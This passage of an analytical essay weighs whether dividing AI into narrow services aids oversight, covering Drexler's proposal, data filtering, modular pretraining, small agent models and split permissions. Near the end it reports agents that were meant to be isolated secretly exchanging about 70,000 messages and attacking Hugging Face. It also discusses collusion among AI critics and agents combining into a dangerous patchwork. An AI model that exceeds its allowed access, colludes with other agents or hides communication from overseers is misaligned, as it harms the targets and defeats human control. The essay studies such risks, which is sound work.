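Drexler agreed that training of this kind might be necessary and that it brought special risks. He argued that a system could learn human skills through exploration without acquiring human goals, and that developers could then transfer the skills to smaller systems with narrower jobs. A service can also choose which bridge to simulate next without having any goal beyond the bridge. His argument shows that a capable system need not have broad goals, but argument alone can't settle whether the cheapest training methods will produce systems without them.

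### One model with many jobs

Drexler revisited his report after the release of GPT-4, a large language model that learned from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and translate. He thought his general picture had held up well, because people were using such models for particular services. But he had expected specialized systems to provide these services, and instead a single model provided many of them. Developers then adapted it to particular tasks through further training or instructions alone.

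Drexler conceded that this weakened his argument that a single general system would be more complicated to build than a set of services. He also thought that general agents might be easier to develop than he had supposed, and that people would probably build them. Language models' lack of fixed goals did not reassure him, because a model that can imitate many kinds of people can also imitate a dangerous agent. He still considered a single powerful agent riskier and harder to develop than an equally capable group of task-focused agents, and knew of no persuasive argument for preferring the single agent.

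Language models also make the comparison with industry closer in one respect. In 2019, Drexler could say that developers built general abilities from narrow parts. A language model is general from the start, so a developer who wants narrow systems has to restrict it, much as the employer in Braverman's account started with a craftsman who knew the whole trade.

But restricting a model's task doesn't remove what it learned in training. A worker who had only ever made pinheads couldn't make a pin, while a language model instructed to check invoices still has most of what it learned about programming, chemistry and people. Developers can keep new facts from it, such as a password or the contents of a file, and deny it tools and permissions. This brings the arrangement closer to separation of duties, which limits permission more than knowledge.

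The cheapest way to get five AI critics is to run one model five times with different instructions, but they may then share the same blind spots. Drexler answered that developers can also make models differ through training, and that they don't have to let the models communicate or remember earlier tasks. These measures would help prevent deliberate collusion, but they would help less with mistakes that the models share because they learned from the same material.

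### Pressure to use agents

Even if services are safer, developers may not use them if agents are more profitable. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argued that agents that act on their own would be more intelligent, efficient and valuable than AI systems that only make predictions or give advice, leaving people to approve and carry out every action. In his view, all problems are fundamentally problems of learning by trial and reward, so a system that can act and learn from the results has an advantage even at tasks that seem to need only calculation.

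This argument is stronger against requiring constant human approval than against limiting systems to bounded tasks. Drexler's services could include agents, and he counted the self-driving car as one. It turns and brakes without human approval, but it doesn't choose its destination. The size of the agent's advantage is also disputable. If most of a system's intelligence comes from learning to predict existing data, as it does in language models, then a version with little freedom to act may be nearly as intelligent as the agent. It would still be slower to use if a person had to approve each step.

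Ngo described how people might lose their role in such an arrangement. Suppose a chief executive gets strategic advice from one AI system and has another carry it out. Once she can no longer improve on either, the company has no reason to keep her. The narrow systems then merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with a goal such as maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

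In his report, Drexler expected senior decision-makers to keep their authority over strategy. He reasoned that AI has to make decisions when speed is critical, as in missile defense or rapid financial trading, but strategic decisions allow more time. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from, so letting the system choose would add a large risk for a small benefit.

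This prediction depends partly on the motive Marglin attributed to employers, since people at the top tend to keep control when they can. It is less convincing about everyone else. An executive may be able to refuse to be replaced, but an inspector who checks an AI system's work usually can't, and cutting her job is an obvious way to save money.

Alexander thought that if services were less effective than an agent, there would eventually be pressure to build the agent, and he didn't understand why Drexler disagreed. Drexler argued that a full set of services would already do everything an agent could, so the agent would add little. He still wrote that somebody would probably build AGI "unless actively prevented", because so many people wanted to, and he hoped that advanced services would by then help to contain it.

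*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to a book about the dangers of AI, argues that developers have a commercial reason to build agents because customers want them. It also argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, whatever their developers intended. Since customers want agents, developers can't count on demand alone to keep people involved in each step. But this demand isn't evidence that a single agent works better than a group of bounded ones, because a customer who asks for an assistant that can book a trip may not care how many systems are behind it.

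### When a developer would divide a system

The dispute about competition comes down to who pays for oversight and who benefits. A developer who considers only its own interest will divide a system for oversight if

s × G > L

where G is the value of the better oversight to everyone it affects, s is the share of that value that the developer captures, and L is what the developer loses in efficiency. In an invented example, G is 100 and L is 20. The last row supposes that 12 of the 20 is business that the developer would lose to rivals with undivided systems, and that a rule now makes the rivals divide theirs too.

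| Situation | s | s × G | L | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer captures half the value | 0.5 | 50 | 20 | Divide |
| Developer captures a tenth | 0.1 | 10 | 20 | Don't divide |
| Developer captures a tenth, but rivals must also divide | 0.1 | 10 | 8 | Divide |

In the first two rows, the developer refuses when the share is below 20 percent, even though oversight would be worth 80 more to everyone together than it costs.

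If Drexler was right that dividing a system does not reduce efficiency, L is zero, and the developer will divide the system even if it receives only a tiny share of the benefit. His critics think L is large. Researchers can measure at least part of L by giving the same work to divided and undivided systems. G is much harder to estimate because it includes accidents that never happen.

The condition also explains why the industrial cases are a poor guide to what AI developers will do. When Ford kept programming in the office at Dearborn, it paid more for each program but received whatever the extra control was worth. Employers who made people work longer or replaced craftsmen with cheaper workers also kept much of the gain. Competition could pass some of that gain on to customers, but s was still high for all these employers. An AI developer gains from oversight when it finds faults sooner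 or wins its customers' trust, but much of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise have been harmed by accidents or misuse.

A developer may also prefer a division that mostly serves its own interests. Separate services could make it easier to charge for each one or to hide how the product works from customers, without helping outsiders inspect it. Such a division would have a high s but a small G.

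Governments could raise s by making developers pay for the harm their systems cause, or reduce L by applying the same rule to competitors. But if the strongest competitors are in another country and don't have to follow the rule, it wouldn't prevent most of the lost business. Ngo warned against relying on worldwide coordination, because people are generally bad at it.

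## How AI capabilities are being separated in 2025 and 2026

Drexler thought that a divided AI system could be as efficient as a single agent, while his critics expected it to be much less efficient. Since 2025, researchers have measured part of this loss in efficiency. Some have kept hazardous knowledge out of language models or confined it to a removable part. Others have handed routine work to small, specialized models. Anthropic has released a single general model with different permissions for different customers.

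### Filtering the training text

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Developers can later teach it to refuse dangerous questions, but the knowledge remains, and someone who can train the model further may be able to recover it. Data filtering instead removes the dangerous text before training starts.

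*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers wanted a model that knew little about weapons-relevant biology but was otherwise normal. To measure that knowledge safely, they used a public set of questions about related but harmless material.

O'Brien and colleagues first searched the documents for keywords and kept those with fewer than two, which cleared more than 90 percent of the collection with little computing. They then used a small model to select which of the remaining documents to remove. This second stage took 0.83 percent as much computing as training the language model. In the strictest version, they skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more keywords, about 8 or 9 percent of the collection.

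The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. They did no better than guessing on one form of the weapons-related test. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on related biology, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

But these models were weaker than others of their size, so the tests could have missed a loss that would matter in a better model. The resistance to further training may also depend on how researchers measure it. *DETER* (2026) found that models of up to 1.03 billion parameters needed only a little further training to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model.

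Filters also remove a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filter in *Deep Ignorance* could catch 98 percent of the hazardous documents, but 56 of every 100 documents it flagged were harmless. Part of the problem is that when a long article contains one hazardous paragraph, a filter for whole documents must either discard the entire article or keep it all.

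In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from training data to make models worse at medicine while preserving their ability in biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents instead was equivalent to training with about a thirtieth of the computing. The token-filtered model scored at about chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

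Filtering might leave a model too ignorant to recognize a danger, as Groves's rule left the staff at Oak Ridge. Rathi and Radford found some evidence against this. Their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. But medical questions are easy to recognize. The danger at Oak Ridge lay in an ordinary-looking tank of solution, and nobody has shown that a filtered model would notice such a hidden danger.

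The loss from filtering could also grow as models get larger. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri (2026) studied filters that remove low-quality rather than hazardous text. His experiments suggest that developers with plentiful computing power and scarce text may do better by keeping even the low-quality text. Such a developer would lose more by discarding 8 percent of its documents than O'Brien and colleagues did, though removing single tokens would waste less text.

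It is hard to tell how much training data AI companies filter out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that companies' published documents about their models often omit how much data they removed and how much computing this took. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is more specific than most. Beam's developers filtered out personal data and sexual content, but they did not use filters designed for individual harms, which they left for future training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends work on filtering but warns that the experiments can be expensive and prone to error.

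### Knowledge in a removable part

A filtered model lacks the removed knowledge no matter who uses it. If a company also wants a version that can help vaccine researchers, it has to train a second model, and another for each further combination of subjects. Shilov and colleagues tried to get two versions from one training run by localizing the knowledge, or confining it to a known part of the model.

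Researchers trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of the network for biology. Training on articles labeled as biology changed only the reserved part. For articles known to be about something else, the researchers switched that part off so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

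The table shows how much computing each method wasted compared with ordinary training. A figure of 38 percent means that an ordinary model would have done equally well with 38 percent less computing. A high figure is the goal for biology.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology articles | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Filter out biology and neighboring subjects | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
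| Localize biology and remove it | 99% | 38% | 5% |

(Filtering shows a gain in general knowledge because those models spent the freed computing on more general text. *Beyond Data Filtering* also gives the 5 percent figure as 6 percent.)

On these figures, filtering out only the biology articles looks like the better choice, because it removes nearly as much biology knowledge and does much less damage to other knowledge. Localization does better when labels are wrong. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, without labels. After the removal, the model was about as good at Spanish as one trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1 percent of the unlabeled amount. Once the part of the model reserved for Spanish had begun to specialize,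 the unlabeled stories mostly changed that part too.

However, the version meant to keep the knowledge didn't learn it well. Before the removal, the Wikipedia model knew only as much biology as an ordinary model trained with 15 percent as much computing power. Loosening the restrictions during training greatly improved this and still allowed strong removal afterward, but Shilov and colleagues describe the findings as early.

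Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each hazardous subject a module of its own. In each layer of the network that has these modules, the output is

C(x) + m₁A₁(x) + m₂A₂(x) + …

where x is the input, C is the core that everyone uses, and each A is the module for one subject. Each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. With four modules there are 2⁴, or 16, possible combinations, and all of them come from one training run. With filtering, each would need its own run.

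Roland and colleagues tested this on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. They compared five of the module combinations with five filtered models and found similar results with a fifth as much training. Turning on all four modules at once did not worsen the results. Running a module added at most 10 percent to the active parameters in the affected layers.

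Removal was far from complete in the harder tests. When Roland and colleagues labeled only half the training text, a model with a module switched off still predicted text on that module's subject as well as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training. With filtering, the model did as well as an ordinary one 85 percent of the way through. Much of this probably reflects general language skill, which helps in predicting any text, and the gap between filtered and ordinary models grew with model size. But the largest model had only 5 billion parameters, and nobody knows how the modules would be affected by the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Roland and colleagues also concede that AI companies may not want the extra complexity.

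Another difficulty, regardless of size, is that the knowledge needed to make a vaccine overlaps with the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Where they are the same, no module can contain one without the other. Drexler expected soft boundaries to work best, and the 38 percent loss in medicine, chemistry and environmental science suggests how large the loss from a hard boundary can be when subjects overlap.

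### Small models for routine steps

Many companies now use language models inside agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps by calling a model repeatedly. One call might sort an email and the next fill in a form. Developers often send every call to the same large model.

Belcak and colleagues argued against this in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025). They said that most calls are narrow and repetitive, so a small model trained for the job should be good enough. By "small" they meant a model that runs on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant most models under 10 billion parameters. They reported that a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion.

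They also explained how to make the change. A developer records all the calls an agent makes, groups similar ones, and trains a small model on each group, using perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 examples. A large model can still handle the difficult steps. This is close to the Babbage principle, since the expensive model no longer does work that a cheaper one can do. It could also help oversight, because the developer ends up with a list of each part's tasks and a record of its work.

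Model prices differ enough for this to matter. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) reports that, within one family of models, a million tokens cost 5 cents from a model with 4 billion parameters and 36 cents from one with 32 billion.

Savings in complete systems have been more modest. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (2026) reports on a home-automation system already in use. Moving suitable calls to small models cut spending on hosted models by 28 percent, and the system completed as many tasks as before. But the best model depended on the kind of call, and a larger one wasn't always better, so the developer had to test each kind separately.

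In *Dr. MAS* (2026), three agents together answered questions by searching for information. Using smaller models for two of them cut the cost by 41.8 percent with almost no loss in performance. The smaller models had 3 billion parameters instead of 7 billion and cost a fifth as much per token, so the saving is about what one would expect if they handled half the tokens. Both sizes count as small by Belcak and colleagues' definition, so the experiment provides little evidence about replacing a large general model.

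*Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It compared a small and a large model on 40 tasks. In the clearest comparison, the large model raised the success rate by 26.7 percentage points and cost 2.7 cents more per task, or about 10 cents per extra success. If a person has to fix each failure, the large model is much cheaper. The gain is uncertain with so few tasks, but even at the low end of the estimated range, 14 points, an extra success would cost only about 19 cents.

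Small differences in reliability also compound over a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability pⁿ.

| Success at each step | Chance of completing 20 steps | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 67% | 13% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

A model that is right 98 percent of the time may be good enough for a short job but useless for a long one. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) cites research suggesting that the problem is even worse than this figure implies, because a model is more likely to make a mistake when its earlier mistakes are still in its context. Checking the work between steps could catch some of them but would reduce the saving.

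Belcak and colleagues acknowledged another objection, that a large general model may be cheap to run because its many customers can keep it busy all day. A specialized model might sit idle between calls. They wrote that "the jury is still out", though they expected better software to reduce the problem.

Some large models have also become cheaper by dividing the work internally. In a mixture-of-experts model, such as the translation system that Drexler discussed, only some of the parameters are active for each token. *MyAG* (2026) estimated costs from the number of active parameters and found that such models offered better performance for the money than ordinary ones. It also warned that small models may need more steps or fail more often. A mixture-of-experts model may be a good substitute for a set of separate specialists if a company only wants to save money, but it is a poor one for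 a person who wants to inspect the work, because the division is hidden inside the model.

Where a small specialist model is cheaper and works as well, the developer can divide the system and gain any benefit to oversight without losing efficiency. This seems true of many routine calls. It is less likely to be true of planning and other difficult steps, where oversight matters most and which Belcak and colleagues were willing to leave to a large model.

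### One model with two sets of permissions

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of organizations that defend computer networks and run infrastructure. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 automatically passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards for Mythos 5.

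In September, Anthropic kept the arrangement for the next versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as two configurations of one model. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 is available only to certain US organizations, for approved work in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

Putting different safeguards on the same model limits who can use a capability, but it doesn't divide the capability. Nachez explains in *Same model, different safeguards* that the safeguards work while the model is running and are separate from its weights, or parameters. A model trained on filtered data has little hazardous knowledge to reveal, whoever is asking. Fable, by contrast, has the same knowledge as Mythos, so the public is protected only as long as the safeguards hold and nobody steals the weights.

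The arrangement also controls the customers more than the AI system. It makes sense if the danger is that people will misuse a model that does what they ask. Limiting the full version to trusted organizations would do little good if the model itself had harmful goals, because those organizations would still be using it. It would be like a finance office checking the identity of everyone who asks for money but letting one clerk carry out every step of a payment.

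Its main advantage is that the company needs only one large model. Much of the burden falls on people with harmless requests. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are dangerous, and that the safeguards catch 95 of them but also flag 1 percent of the harmless ones. The safeguards would then pass on about 10,100 requests, fewer than 1 in 100 of them dangerous. People whose harmless requests were flagged would still get an answer, but from a weaker model. A real system may make fewer mistakes, but as long as dangerous requests are rare, even a low error rate will affect many more harmless requests than dangerous ones.

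Removable modules could make this a partial division. Roland and colleagues suggest that a company could switch on the virology module only for approved users, or delete it before releasing the weights publicly. The released copy would then lack most of the virology knowledge. The company would still have the complete model, so a thief who got into its computers could take everything.

### Whether the parts stay separate

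Filtered models can still use knowledge they did not learn in training if it is supplied to them. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models questions together with a passage containing the answer, the models did well. The researchers saw a possible benefit in this, since a company could give trusted users a model connected to a database of hazardous knowledge and give everyone else the same model without the database. But it also means that a person, search tool or other AI system can supply the knowledge that filtering was meant to keep from the model.

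*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that general intelligence may first appear in a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is general by itself. One agent might be good at finding information, another at writing software and a third at managing money. They could combine their skills as people do in a company, or trade in a market where no one is in charge. A developer could test each agent, find that none could do anything dangerous alone, and still miss what they could do together.

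*Distributional AGI Safety* notes that narrow specialists may be cheaper for some functions. If so, the low prices that make division attractive will also lead to many specialists working side by side, with commercial reasons to connect them. This is a forecast, however, and it doesn't show how capable such a patchwork would be. A long chain of agents can fail in the same way as a long series of steps, unless some agents catch the others' mistakes.

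In July 2026, separation failed on a large scale when agents that OpenAI was running attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, later sent investigators to OpenAI. In a passage that Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

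Drexler counted a large number of systems as an obstacle to collusion, but the incident suggests that large numbers also make agents harder to isolate. To isolate 1,200 agents completely, a developer has to prevent contact between all of the about 719,000 possible pairs. The agents also didn't need everyone's cooperation to exchange messages, just as fraud in a finance office requires only the clerks whose combined duties make it possible.

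These agents were general, so the incident does not test Drexler's proposal to use narrow ones. OpenAI had separated them from one another without giving each a different, limited set of abilities. Narrow agents might have been less able to make contact or to act on it. But specialists have to pass work to one another to be useful, so a developer can't isolate them completely. The developer can only restrict what they pass on and keep a record that people can check.
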